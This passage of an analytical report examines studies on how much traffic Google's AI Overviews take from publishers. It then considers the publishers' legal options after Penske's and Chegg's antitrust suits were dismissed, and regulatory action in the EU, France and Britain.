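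A year later, Pew's researchers returned to this problem in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026), which took account of the length and form of each query and each person's usual habits. For short keyword searches, the odds of a click were still only about half as high with an AI Overview as without one, and the gap narrowed somewhat as queries got longer. The researchers say their data still can't establish cause. A model like theirs can't distinguish "capital of Australia" from "Sydney hotel deals" by length or form, since each has three words and neither is a question, but only the person looking for hotel deals needs a website.

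Google told PPC Land that Pew had used "a flawed methodology and skewed queryset". The method does have a weakness, because Pew repeated the searches in April to learn which ones produced an AI Overview, and some people had seen a different page from the one Pew recorded. But random errors like these would normally make the gap look smaller than it was.

### Publishers' own figures

Digital Content Next, the trade group that Jason Kint runs, asked 19 of its roughly 40 member companies about their visits from Google over eight weeks in May and June 2025. Digiday's *Google AI Overviews linked to 25% drop in publisher referral traffic* reports a median decline of 10% from a year earlier, with 7% for news brands and 14% for the others. The 25% in the headline is the top of the range in which most companies' losses fell. Singh cites it as an estimate of the decline itself, which makes the losses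 sound much larger than the survey found.

Kint (2025), in *Facts*, calls the numbers "damning", and he told Digiday that AI Overviews directly caused the losses. The survey can't show this, because a comparison of one year with the next also reflects changes in the news, in Google's rankings and in people's use of chatbots.

Authoritas, a search marketing company, analyzed 3,500 search terms drawn from British news stories of April 2025 (Brooker, 2025, *AI Overviews cutting publisher clickthrough rates by 50%, new report finds*). It estimated that publishers' click-through rate, the share of searches that lead to a click, fell by 47.5% on desktop computers and 37.7% on phones when an AI Overview appeared. It had to estimate clicks from a link's position on the page because Google won't release the actual data. Google called the study "inaccurate" and said the terms didn't represent all the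 searches that bring people to news sites.

12.2% of the terms produced an AI Overview. If every term drew the same number of clicks, a 47.5% fall on those terms would reduce clicks across the whole set by about 6%. Half of the health and horoscope terms produced an Overview, so a publisher that relied on those topics would lose about 24% by the same calculation.

British magazine publishers reported some of the sharpest declines. One publisher's click-through rate for a query about getting rid of an insect fell from 5.1% to 0.6% in a year, even though its link still ranked on the first page and appeared about as often as before. At a car publisher, traffic to articles that ranked first fell by 25%. The publishers' trade body chose these cases for a submission to the competition regulator, so they are probably among the worst it could find.

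### The two figures in Penske's case

Penske Media Corporation told the court that AI Overviews cut the click-through rate of the top organic result by as much as 34.5%. That figure matches an April 2025 analysis by Ahrefs, which sells search marketing software. Ahrefs repeated the analysis with 300,000 search terms and reported a 58% reduction in February 2026, according to PPC Land. Both figures are correlations and cover only the top result, which gets the most clicks.

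Penske also cited an estimate by the data company Similarweb that 83% of searches with an AI Overview end without a click. Many searches end without a click whether or not an AI Overview appears, so this figure doesn't measure lost traffic. Penske cited another estimate, by the consultancy Bain, that 60% of all Google searches end this way, and UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports an estimate of up to 68% for the United States in early 2026. Measuring the effect of AI Overviews requires knowing how often the same searches would have ended without a click if Google had shown only links.

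### A randomized experiment

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, measured how much traffic AI Overviews take from websites by hiding the overviews from a random group of people. They recruited 1,065 Americans through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research, and had them use a Chrome extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. The extension randomly assigned 374 people to see no AI Overviews, with the other results moved up to fill the space, and 396 to see Google as usual. It sent the other 295 to AI Mode, but many of them dropped out or found ways around it, so their results are less reliable. In the first two groups, more than 95% of people either noticed no change or weren't sure.

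The two main groups ran 70,132 searches. About 42% triggered an AI Overview, or would have shown one if the extension hadn't removed it. The extension recorded which ones, so Agarwal and Sen could compare the same kind of search with and without an Overview.

| | AI Overviews shown | AI Overviews hidden |
|---|---|---|
| **Searches that triggered an AI Overview** | | |
| Organic clicks per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
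| Share with no organic click | 72% | 54% |
| Organic clicks per search, AI Overview at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Organic clicks per search, AI Overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| **Searches that did not trigger one** | | |
| Organic clicks per search | 0.63 | 0.66 |

Clicks fell from 0.61 to 0.38, a loss of 38%, which Agarwal and Sen later revised to 39.8%. They counted clicks to outside websites from anywhere on the page, including links inside the AI Overview, so the loss already accounts for visits from those links. The last row checks the method using pages that the extension didn't change, where the difference between the groups was too small to be meaningful.

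Even when people saw no AI Overview, 54% of these searches ended without a click, as the second row shows. Penske's argument does not include this figure.

Across all searches in the table, people who saw Google as usual made about 52.5 organic clicks per 100 searches (42 searches at 0.38 clicks each and 58 at 0.63). Without AI Overviews, they would have made about 62.2, so the loss is about 16%. It will grow if Google shows AI Overviews more often.

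Nearly all of the loss came from AI Overviews at the top of the page, where Google puts more than 80% of them. When an AI Overview appeared above the first organic result, that result got 0.12 clicks per search instead of 0.23, a fall of almost half, which is within the range Ahrefs had estimated. But Google may choose the lower position for different kinds of queries, so the experiment doesn't prove that moving AI Overviews down would restore the clicks.

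In Agarwal and Sen's study, people with AI Overviews hidden rated Google's results as highly as everyone else and found information just as easily. Radsch (2026) concludes in the headline of *No Cure Without Evidence?* that AI Overviews "give users nothing". This goes too far, because Agarwal and Sen surveyed people after two weeks about their searching in general, and someone who saved ten seconds on a few dozen searches might not mention it.

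The participants were also fairly active users on desktop computers, and the results for phones could differ. Still, no other study of AI Overviews separates cause from coincidence this well. *Examining New Research* (Lazuk, 2026) discusses another experiment, which Stephanie Wang and four colleagues published in August 2026. According to its title, that experiment also found that AI Overviews reduce referrals to publishers without improving users' experience.

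### Wikipedia in English, German and French

*Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan, 2026) studies Wikipedia, which publishes the number of visits each article gets from search engines. Google made AI Overviews standard in the United States in May 2024 but didn't bring them to the European Union until early 2025. About 40% of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, while German Wikipedia's readers are mostly in Germany. The German version of an article therefore gives some idea of how traffic to the English version would have changed without AI Overviews.

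The average English article in a sample of about 500,000 got 4,222 search visits a month before May 2024 and 3,559 in the rest of the year, a fall of 16%. But visits to the same articles in German also fell, from 624 to 557, or 11%. If the English articles had followed the German ones, they would have had about 3,764 visits. They had 5.45% fewer than that, which is the estimated effect of AI Overviews. A comparison with the French articles gives an estimate of 4.82%.

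Most of the decline in traffic to the English edition also occurred in the German edition, without AI Overviews, so it probably had other causes. Publishers who report a year-on-year decline have no similar comparison to separate the effect of AI Overviews from other causes.

The 5% figure probably understates the effect on a typical American reader's visits. If the whole loss came from American readers, their visits would have fallen by about 13%, though readers in some other countries also began to see AI Overviews in 2024. Google showed AI Overviews less often that year than it does now. Wikipedia is also among the sources they cite most, so it may regain some visits that other sites don't.

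The estimate isn't very robust. It assumes that English and German traffic would have kept moving together, but the two had already drifted apart a little before May 2024. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found that the result holds with further drift of up to 40% of the largest earlier change, or 35% for French. Their comparison with Japanese gave a fall of 16.5%, but over a shorter period and with a less similar audience. An earlier version of the paper put the loss at about 15%, and other researchers still cite that number. Southern (2026) reports in *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* that Google disputes the measure of referrals.

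### Google's claims and the data behind them

Google's fullest public answer is *AI in Search is driving more queries and higher quality clicks*, by its head of Search, Reid (2025). Reid wrote that total organic clicks from Google to websites had been "relatively stable" over the previous year and that Google was sending slightly more "quality clicks", meaning visits in which the user doesn't quickly go back. Reid gave no figures for either claim.

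Total clicks could stay stable even if AI Overviews reduce clicks per search, as Agarwal and Sen found, if people search more. If clicks per search fell by 16%, searches would have to rise by about 19% to make up for it. Reid says people are searching more but doesn't say how much more. Agarwal and Sen found no difference in the number of searches between people who saw AI Overviews and people who didn't, though two weeks may be too short for new habits to form.

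Penske's sites could lose traffic even if the total were stable. Reid acknowledges that traffic is moving from some sites to others and names forums, videos and podcasts among those gaining it. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan mention a study that provides some independent evidence for this, in which Reddit communities got more comments and commenters after exposure to AI Overviews.

The claim about quality has less support. Reid said in an interview, summarized in Search Engine Land's *Google's Liz Reid on AI search changes, query shifts, and AI slop*, that AI mostly removes "bounce" clicks, in which someone grabs a quick fact and leaves. If so, the remaining visits should last longer on average, but Agarwal and Sen found no difference in how long people stayed or how often they left at once. Short visits also earn money for publishers that sell advertisements, since the page shows its ads either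 way. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a page view earns roughly one to three cents.

In July 2026, Google senior vice president Nick Fox wrote that the AI features in Google Search alone were sending "billions of clicks" to websites every week. PPC Land notes that Fox didn't say how many searches produced those clicks. His figure could be accurate even if websites were losing a lot of traffic, because it doesn't show how many clicks the same searches would have produced without AI.

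Google could settle much of this by releasing its own data, and it has released a little. Google's *Introducing Search Generative AI performance reports in Search Console* (2026) announced a report that shows site owners how often their pages appear in AI Overviews and similar features, but not how often anyone clicks. Google later gave the report to many more sites, still without clicks or queries, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Search Console Generative AI Performance Report Expands To More*. A publisher can see its total clicks from Google but can't tell which came from search results with an AI Overview.

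### Why the estimates are so far apart

Estimates of the lost traffic differ partly because studies disagree on how often AI Overviews appear. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) covered 55,393 trending American searches run in March and April 2026 and found AI Overviews in a much smaller share of searches than Agarwal and Sen had found two months earlier.

| Searches | Date | Share with an AI Overview |
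|---|---|---|
| American adults' own searches | March 2025 | 18% |
| British news terms | April 2025 | 12% |
| American desktop users' own searches | January–February 2026 | 42% |
| Trending American searches | March–April 2026 | 14% |
| Trending American searches phrased as questions | March–April 2026 | 65% |

The type of query explains most of the difference between the last two rows. Judging by the overall average, only about 8% of the trending searches can have been questions. A site that answers questions will therefore lose far more traffic than one that people look for by name, even if each AI Overview has the same effect on both.

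Rank matters too, because the links at the top of the page have the most clicks to lose. A publisher's size also seems to matter. According to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat, reported by Neowin, sites with 1,000 to 10,000 page views a day lost 60% of their Google referrals over two years, while sites with 10,000 to 100,000 lost 47%. Small sites may suffer more because fewer readers know their names and go to them directly. The figures don't show how much of either loss came from AI Overviews.

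Google introduced AI Overviews at different times in different countries, so a worldwide average for 2024 combines Americans who saw them every day with Germans who saw none.

The largest figures in the press usually measure more than the effect of AI Overviews. University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* reports Chartbeat's finding that Google search traffic to more than 2,500 news sites around the world fell by 33% in the year to November 2025. Southern (2026), in *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*, covers a similar loss at one large publisher. Even if AI Overviews had gone from nothing to 42% of searches in a single year, the experiment's results would explain a fall of only about 16%. Some publishers may depend more heavily than others on the affected searches, but AI Overviews alone seem unlikely to account for the rest.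 Chartbeat's comparison also starts in November 2024, when the American presidential election probably made traffic to news sites unusually high.

Figures for total visits measure the effect of AI Overviews even less directly, because they include people who type in a site's address, and AI Overviews have little to do with those visits. Michigan Public's *Online news publishers face 'extinction-level event' from Google's AI-powered search* (2025) reports that visits to CNN's website fell by about 30% in a year, and to Business Insider's and HuffPost's by about 40%, but cautions that many factors affect traffic. *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (2025) finds that direct visits to news publishers also declined after May 2024, and notes that Google made a major change to its rankings that August. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell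 by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, but AI Overviews didn't exist for the first two of those three years.

### The legal weight of the loss

In September 2025, when Mehta refused to order an opt-out in the government's case, he wrote that he had heard from no publisher and that "there can be no cure without evidence to support it". Radsch argues that such evidence now exists and that regulators abroad can still use it, though it came too late for that case.

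Evidence from a randomized experiment would not have helped Chegg and Penske a year later. The government had to prove its facts at a trial on remedies, but in deciding Google's motions to dismiss, Mehta was already assuming the losses that such evidence would have supported. Proof of how many readers Penske lost would not have shown that Google had agreed to send them or that AI Overviews are a separate product from Search.

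If the suits had gone further, the traffic figures would have mattered a great deal, and not only for damages. A court weighing harm to competition against benefits to users would also have been interested in the survey results. Google says AI Overviews obviously improve Search, and evidence that people are just as satisfied without them counters that claim better than any count of lost clicks. Agarwal and Sen say their experiment doesn't establish an antitrust violation.

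Even then, Penske couldn't simply have claimed the 40%. The experiment measures the effect of AI Overviews, but Penske's complaint was about how Google got the content for them. If Google had paid every publisher a fair price, the summaries would still have appeared at the top of the page, and many readers would still have stopped there. None of these studies measures how many visits Penske lost because of the way Google obtained the articles.

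## What American publishers can still do

Chegg and Penske could appeal Mehta's dismissal of their suits. Publishers can also sue for copyright infringement, license their work to Google or ask lawmakers for help. None of these routes requires proof that Google promised to send anyone traffic.

### An appeal to the D.C. Circuit

The ruling can be appealed, as Abu-Fadel notes, and an appeal would go to the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit. The losing side in a federal civil case normally has 30 days to file a notice of appeal. If Mehta's order of September 30 ended the two cases, the companies had until October 30. But the rules also require a judgment in a separate document, and without one the deadline could fall as late as the end of March 2027.

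News reports of the ruling don't mention a notice of appeal from either company, but most appeared within a week. An account of Chegg's results of November 3, four days after the usual deadline to appeal, doesn't mention one either. *Publishers lose Google case, for now* (Dudley, 2026) reports that in March one of the newspaper publishers behind *Helena* said the group might appeal the ruling in that case. If it did, the D.C. Circuit may decide whether publishers have standing before it considers any appeal from Penske.

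An appeals court reviews a dismissal without deferring to the trial judge, which would help Penske because its best remaining arguments are legal ones. Penske could argue that publishers made an agreement when they gave in to Google's terms, as older cases on unwilling compliance suggest. It could also argue that Mehta shouldn't have decided whether AI Overviews are a separate product before seeing evidence of what users want.

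On appeal, the D.C. Circuit can uphold a dismissal for any reason the record supports, including reasons the trial judge didn't give. Google could again argue that publishers remain free to sell the same articles to every other AI company, and Penske may find that harder to answer than the lack of an agreement. An appeal also carries some risk for other publishers, because a D.C. Circuit decision would bind every federal trial judge in Washington, whereas Mehta's opinion doesn't bind other judges.

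A win on appeal would only send the suits back to Mehta for discovery. Bloomberg Law estimates that an appeal takes about a year from notice to decision, so a ruling would come in late 2027. By then the same appeals court will probably have ruled on Google's appeal in the government's case, and if Google wins, publishers may have to prove its monopoly themselves.

### Amending the complaint or starting again

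Google told Mehta that Penske's claims "cannot be cured", according to The Fashion Law. In the D.C. Circuit, a judge should bar a plaintiff from refiling only if no further facts could fix the complaint. That test is hard for Google to meet because the missing fact is a promise, and a single email containing one might be enough. But Penske doesn't have such an email, and it can't demand Google's files until a complaint survives a motion to dismiss.

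In its brief opposing dismissal, Penske asked for permission to amend its complaint, but that may not have been enough. The D.C. Circuit has held that a bare request in such a brief doesn't count as a motion to amend. Penske's request was not quite bare, because it gave some reasons, mainly new data on clicks and licensing. Once a case has ended, a plaintiff usually has to ask the judge to reopen the judgment before it can amend, and must do so within 28 days, or by October 28 in this case. A timely request would also have postponed the deadline for an appeal.

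In a new complaint, publishers would probably do best to allege the tie Singh proposes between content for indexing and content for AI use, which avoids Mehta's reported objections to the earlier complaints. But Mehta doubted in *Helena* that Google buys content from publishers at all, and he would decide whether to accept the new complaint.

Another publisher could try the same theory in another court. Private antitrust claims have a four-year time limit, so a claim based on the launch of AI Overviews in May 2024 should be possible to file until May 2028. The federal court for northern California, where Yelp's tying claim survived, is an obvious choice, though Google could ask to move the case to Washington. Coverage of the September ruling doesn't mention any other publisher with a pending antitrust suit over AI search.

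### Suits over Google's advertising technology

Publishers are doing much better in other antitrust cases, over the software that sells advertising space on their sites. The federal government and 17 states sued Google over this business in 2023. In 2025 a Virginia court found that Google had "willfully engaged in a series of anticompetitive acts" to monopolize two parts of it. Penske quotes this finding in a suit of its own, which MediaPost covers in *Google Hot Spot*.

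Gannett (now USA TODAY Co.), the *Daily Mail* and a class of website publishers are suing Google in New York. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that they are urging the judge not to postpone the trial while Google appeals the Virginia ruling. Gannett's trial is due to begin on April 5, 2027, and the company estimates its damages at $901 million through 2024, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *USA TODAY (TDAY) Q3 2026* (2026). If Gannett won in full, triple damages would bring it about $2.7 billion, roughly three times its market value.

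These suits avoid most of the problems that led to the dismissal of Penske's case over AI Overviews. Publishers used Google's advertising tools under contract, so they were customers in the markets that Google monopolized, and standing is much less of an obstacle. The government had already proved conduct that hurt them, which it hadn't done in the search case. Dudley thought in March that the advertising ruling might be the stronger basis for publishers' suits, and the September decision supports that view.

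The money would compensate publishers for what Google did to their advertising sales, but the suits can't change what Google shows on its results page. They also do little for a company like Chegg, which earns most of its revenue from subscriptions. And if Google wins its appeal of the Virginia ruling, publishers will lose the finding that makes these cases comparatively easy.

### What a copyright suit would ask

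A copyright plaintiff must show that it owns a work and that the defendant copied protected expression from it. It doesn't have to define a market or prove a monopoly. Google's main defense would be fair use, which allows some copying without permission.

An AI Overview could infringe copyright when Google copies the page and again when the model writes its summary. The copying is easy to prove because Google's own documentation describes it. Infringement in the summary is harder to prove because copyright protects the way an article is written but not the facts in it.

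Copyright can leave much of the work behind a story unprotected. Andrew Bagley, who publishes three weekly papers in Arkansas, told Dudley that his staff once obtained exclusive police bodycam footage and put the story behind a paywall. Someone posted the footage on YouTube, and Google's results sent people there, while Bagley's story appeared on the second page. The paper had spent time and money getting the footage, but it probably had no copyright in it because the police filmed it. An AI Overview that reported what the footage showed would be just as hard to challenge.

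Summaries can still infringe if they borrow enough of the writing. In November 2025 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss a suit by a group of publishers against the AI company Cohere. The publishers had given examples of summaries that followed their articles' organization and style closely. Penske would have trouble using that ruling for most AI Overviews and would have to find ones that are substantially similar to its articles, because it conceded in its complaint that they often aren't.

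Google has a helpful precedent for the first copy from its book-scanning project. A federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that Google could copy millions of books to make them searchable, partly because the short snippets it showed were a poor substitute for reading the book. An AI Overview is different because Google designs it to answer the searcher's question. Google could also argue that publishers gave it permission. In *Field v. Google* (2006), a writer sued over copies of his pages that Google kept and showed to searchers. He lost partly because he knew about a tag that would have stopped Google and chose not to use it.

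That defense has been weaker for AI Overviews because the available tags also damaged a site's ordinary search listing. The separate control that Google began testing in June 2026 could change this. A publisher that can use the control but doesn't will appear to have consented. If a publisher uses it and its articles still appear in the summaries, it will have an unusually clear complaint.

None of the coverage of the September ruling mentions an American copyright suit over AI Overviews. The decided cases mostly concern training, and the early ones went badly for writers. In June 2025 a judge in San Francisco held that Anthropic could lawfully train its Claude chatbot on copyrighted books. CJR (2025) reports that another federal judge then threw out a suit against Meta by Sarah Silverman and other authors because he considered their arguments invalid. That judge also wrote that authors with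 better evidence of harm to their sales might often win. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion over pirated copies of books, which the ruling in its favor hadn't excused.

### *Thomson Reuters v. Ross*

Publishers' best recent news on copyright is that the Third Circuit upheld Thomson Reuters' win against the legal research startup Ross Intelligence, as Abu-Fadel reports. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a database whose editors write short summaries, called headnotes, of the legal points in each court decision. Ross trained a competing search tool on questions and answers that a contractor had written with the help of those headnotes.

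In February 2025 the trial judge found that Ross had infringed 2,243 headnotes and rejected its fair use defense. He thought the four factors courts weigh in deciding fair use split two to two, but that the last one mattered most.

| Factor | Trial judge's view in *Ross* | How AI Overviews compare |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the copying | For Thomson Reuters, because Ross was building a commercial rival | Google's use is commercial, but it can say that the summaries help people search |
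| Nature of the original | For Ross, because headnotes involve little creativity | News reports are mostly factual, while an essay or interview gets more protection |
| Amount copied | For Ross, because its users never saw the headnotes | Google copies whole pages and shows users a paraphrase |
| Effect on the market | For Thomson Reuters, because Ross threatened both Westlaw and a possible market for training data | People click through less often, and some AI companies pay for the same use |

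The traffic studies could finally matter for the last row, because a judge deciding fair use has to consider whether the copying takes customers from the original. Agarwal and Sen's experiment is good evidence on that question, but it's incomplete because some of the people who didn't click only wanted a fact. If a reader learns a concert date from an AI Overview and doesn't visit *Billboard*, the magazine loses a visit, but copyright doesn't entitle it to that visit.

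Judges also disagree about whether lost license fees count. The trial judge in *Ross* gave weight to a possible market for AI training data. The judges in the Anthropic and Meta cases thought this reasoning was circular, since a copyright owner can always say it would have charged for the disputed use. Publishers have a better answer to this objection than the authors in those cases did, at least for grounding, because Google now pays some publishers to use their content that way.

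*Ross* still doesn't decide whether AI Overviews are lawful. Ross's tool returned passages from court decisions rather than writing summaries. The case was about copying to train a system, whereas publishers mainly complain that AI Overviews retrieve their latest articles to answer questions. Google also sends some visitors to the sites it copies, unlike Ross, which sent none to Westlaw.

The Third Circuit's decision binds federal judges only in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands. Google is organized in Delaware, so a publisher could sue it there. Google would probably ask to move the case to California, where the Anthropic and Meta rulings came from.

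A court can award a winning publisher between $750 and $30,000 for each work registered with the Copyright Office in time, without proof of loss, and up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. For 1,000 articles, the total could range from $750,000 to $150 million. Unregistered articles are worth much less in court, because their owner must register them before suing and can then usually recover only its actual losses and the infringer's profits. Large publishers can manage the paperwork, but it may be harder for Bagley, who runs his three papers with two part-time employees and some freelancers. The freelancers may also own the copyright in their own articles.

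Federal copyright law could also block Chegg's and Penske's unjust enrichment claims if they took them to a California court, because it displaces state claims that amount to a complaint about copying. Google would surely cite *Best Carpet Values v. Google* (2024), in which a federal appeals court used that rule to reject website owners' claims over advertisements Google placed on its display of their pages.

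### What Google already pays

Google has begun to pay some publishers without a court order. PYMNTS, citing The Verge, says that a pilot pays roughly 100 publishers for their contributions to AI Overviews, AI Mode and Gemini. Abu-Fadel writes that a publisher gets paid when its content "significantly contributes" to some of the answers. These accounts don't give the rates, explain how Google decides what is significant, or say whether a publisher gives up any legal claims by joining.

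Publishers can use the traffic figures to estimate roughly what a fair rate would have to cover. In Agarwal and Sen's experiment, searches with an AI Overview produced 0.23 fewer clicks each than similar searches without one. If a page view earns a publisher one to three cents and each visitor reads one page, every thousand AI Overviews cost websites between $2.30 and $6.90 in total. A publisher that would have received a tenth of those clicks would need 23 to 69 cents per thousand AI Overviews to break even.

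That would cover only lost advertising, with nothing for lost subscriptions or the article's value to Google. Google could also pay much less than the break-even rate, because a publisher that can't keep its articles out of the summaries without damaging its listing is better off accepting any fee than getting nothing.

The ruling makes that problem worse. According to Tobitt, Judge Mehta found that publishers had "voluntarily acceded" to a price of zero for crawling. Google's negotiators can cite that finding.

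Publishers still have some leverage. Google presumably pays them partly to get reliable access to good material and partly to reduce the risk of copyright suits and regulation, and Mehta's ruling doesn't affect either reason very much. A working opt-out would help publishers most in negotiations, because they could then withhold their articles from the summaries until Google made an acceptable offer. But withholding articles works well only if they are hard to replace. If ten sites report the same product launch, Google can do without any one of them.

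A signed license could also help publishers in later antitrust cases because it would contain the negotiated terms that Mehta couldn't find. If Google ever suggested that a publisher's search listing depended on signing, the publisher would have much better evidence than Penske had that Google was imposing a condition, though Google's lawyers will presumably try to prevent any such suggestion.

Private deals help only the publishers that sign them. Jason Henderson, a lawyer whose view Abu-Fadel summarizes, argues that a lawsuit can set a public precedent, while a contract binds only its parties. If the pilot stays at around 100 publishers, nearly all website owners will still get nothing.

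### Bills in Congress and the states

Mehta suggested that the economic harm from innovation was a matter for Congress, and publishers have been asking Congress for help since well before AI Overviews. Bagley told Dudley that "there should have been legislative intervention" so that his papers wouldn't have needed to sue. Dudley thinks the news industry may have to revive its campaign for a federal bargaining law like those in Canada and Australia.

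The main American model is the Journalism Competition and Preservation Act. Publishers that agree among themselves on a price normally risk breaking antitrust law, even when the buyer is as large as Google. The bill would let them bargain jointly with the largest platforms over the terms on which those platforms use their content, and would send the dispute to arbitration if talks failed. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved versions in 2022 and 2023, but the full Senate never voted on either.

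This would address one of the publishers' problems, that each is easy to replace individually but not as a group. It also covers crawling and indexing, so publishers could bargain without first winning an argument about fair use. But the bill was limited to news organizations with fewer than 1,500 employees. Penske might qualify for at least some of its titles, but Chegg would not. The large platforms fought the bill hard, and Meta threatened to remove news from its services if it passed.

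Two more recent bills, both introduced in July 2025, deal with AI directly. The AI Accountability and Personal Data Protection Act, introduced by senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would let people sue companies that train AI on their copyrighted work without consent. The TRAIN Act would help copyright owners find out whether a company had used their work for training.

Both bills focus on training, so they would help less against AI Overviews than they first appear to. Publishers can often tell without a subpoena that Google uses their articles for grounding, because they can see their own links in the summary. A law that required consent for training but not for grounding could have almost no effect on AI Overviews. A more useful bill would require a search engine to get separate permission for grounding and forbid it to demote a site that refused. Any bill that Congress hasn't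 passed by January 3, 2027, will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

States can act faster but have less power. In 2024, California considered a bill to make large platforms pay for news, then dropped it in return for a five-year program in which Google and the state would fund journalism and AI projects. The deal did not oblige Google to pay for the news it used. Supporters valued the deal at nearly $250 million, though the state later cut its first contribution from $30 million to $10 million.

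If a state passed such a law, the law would face the same obstacle as Chegg's and Penske's unjust enrichment claims, which is conflict with federal copyright law. In 2022 a federal judge blocked a Maryland law on that ground. It required publishers to license e-books to libraries on reasonable terms. A law requiring Google to pay for articles would help copyright owners instead of restricting them, but Google could still argue that only Congress may decide which uses of a published work require payment.

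## How regulators outside the United States treat the same conduct

Mehta thought the harm to publishers was a matter for Congress. The European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, and Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) already have powers that cover it, and neither has to show that Google agreed to send anyone visitors. The Commission is investigating whether Google treats publishers unfairly. The CMA has gone further and ordered Google to let publishers keep their work out of its AI answers.

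### Abuse of a dominant position

EU competition law is divided similarly to the Sherman Act. Article 101 of the main EU treaty covers agreements between companies, and Article 102 covers abuse of a dominant position, which a company can commit alone.

Unlike Section 2, which covers only improper ways of gaining or keeping a monopoly, Article 102 also prohibits a dominant company from exploiting the businesses it deals with. The treaty's first example of abuse is imposing "unfair purchase or selling prices or other unfair trading conditions".

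*BRT v SABAM* (1974) concerned a Belgian society that managed composers' copyrights. The EU's Court of Justice held that such a society could abuse its position by imposing obligations that it didn't need for its work and that unfairly limited members' control over their copyrights. By that standard, the Commission might ask whether Google needs to use an article in AI answers in order to list it in Search. Google can hardly argue that it does now that it lets some sites appear in Search without being used in AI answers, but it could still try to justify the condition by its benefits to users.

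Google's argument from *Trinko*, that it may refuse to deal on a publisher's terms, would also be weaker in Europe. The Court of Justice applies a strict test before finding abuse when a dominant company refuses to supply something. In *Slovak Telekom* (2021), the court held that this test doesn't apply when the company agrees to supply but imposes unfair terms.

Unfair prices are harder to prove. In *CICCE* (1985), film producers complained that French television companies paid too little for the right to show their films. The Commission rejected the complaint and the court upheld its decision, because films differ so much in value that general evidence of low fees didn't show that the fee for any particular film was unfair. Google could argue that articles also differ too much in value for general evidence to be enough.

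### The Commission's investigation

The European Commission opened its case, AT.40983, on December 9, 2025. Its announcement, *Commission opens investigation into possible anticompetitive conduct by Google*, sets out two concerns. The first is that Google may have used publishers' pages for AI Overviews and AI Mode "without appropriate compensation" and without letting publishers refuse unless they gave up their place in Search. The second is that people who upload videos to YouTube must let Google train AI on those videos without payment, while YouTube's rules bar rival AI developers from doing the same.

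These facts could support a claim that Google exploits publishers and video makers, a claim that it shuts out rivals, or both. The second claim looks much stronger for YouTube, because YouTube's rules keep the videos from Google's competitors. Publishers, however, can still license their articles to OpenAI, which was one of Google's better arguments against Penske.

For publishers, a lot depends on the claim of unfair terms, which is a less familiar kind of claim. The law firm Macfarlanes' *AI tools under the antitrust spotlight* calls the European Commission's focus on such terms "more novel" and notes that an earlier Commission policy brief had not explored exploitative abuse. The guidelines the Commission has adopted on Article 102 don't help much either, since they concern conduct that excludes competitors.

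Opening a case does not mean the Commission has found against Google, and it has no deadline for finishing. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google’s AI opt-out is any use*, the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire in July 2026 asking whether they planned to use Google's new opt-out and what would persuade them to. Answers were due on August 28.

On October 29, five French trade groups announced a complaint to the Commission about the AI features, which Google had launched in France on July 22. They say publishers depend on Google to reach readers but have no "effective control" over the use of their work. The public statement contains no traffic figures (Rijo, 2026, *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*), so it's hard to tell how much the complaint adds. The investigation was still open at that point and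 could end with a fine of up to 10% of Google's worldwide annual revenue or binding changes to its conduct.

Press Gazette quotes Google as saying that the complaint behind the case "risks stifling innovation in a market that is more competitive than ever". It also reports a call for the Commission to impose temporary measures, which the Commission can do in urgent cases but very rarely has.

In a separate decision, *Case DMA.100193* (2026), dated July 23, the European Commission found that Google ranks its own shopping, flight, train and hotel services more favorably in Search. It acted under the Digital Markets Act, which imposes fixed duties on the largest platforms. The decision is easy to confuse with this case, but the breach it found concerns the ranking of those services, not payment for publishers' content.

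### France and a promise in writing

French newspapers have also gone to their national competition authority. *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that a press association asked the authority in August 2026 to make Google pay for AI Overviews. The request may face a procedural obstacle, because once the Commission opens a case, national authorities lose the power to apply EU competition rules to the same practices.

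The French authority does have another basis for acting, the binding commitments Google gave it in 2022 to negotiate in good faith with the press over payment for displaying press content. In March 2024, the authority fined Google €250 million for breaking some of them. One reason was that Google had used press content for its Bard chatbot, later renamed Gemini, without telling publishers. For a time, Google had also given them no way to refuse this use without affecting how their content appeared elsewhere on Google.

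That is close to Penske's complaint about AI Overviews. But the French authority was enforcing Google's written commitments, and Penske had no such commitment.

### Britain's rules for Google Search

The CMA can impose rules on Google without finding that it broke the law. Under a 2024 act, it can give a company "strategic market status" if the company has substantial, entrenched market power and a position of strategic significance in a digital activity. It can then set rules for that company, called conduct requirements, if they are proportionate and serve one of the act's aims. The CMA gave Google this status in general search on October 10, 2025, proposed rules on publishers' content on January 28, 2026, and imposed them on June 3.

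The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) requires Google to let publishers withhold their pages from both grounding and training, in Search and in other products such as Gemini. Google doesn't have to remove what its models have already learned. It may not lower a site's ranking or change its ordinary listing because the site opted out, which deals with the main drawback of the older nosnippet tag. It also may not get around an opt-out by, for example, paying another company to crawl the site. It may still use open-source datasets that happen to contain the same articles, though many publishers objected to this.

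Google must also credit its sources clearly and tell publishers how often people see and click their links in AI features. It must label visits from those features so that publishers can judge whether these readers stay longer or buy more. These requirements would supply some of the data missing from the dispute over lost traffic, but they would not show how many people would have clicked if Google had shown no summary.

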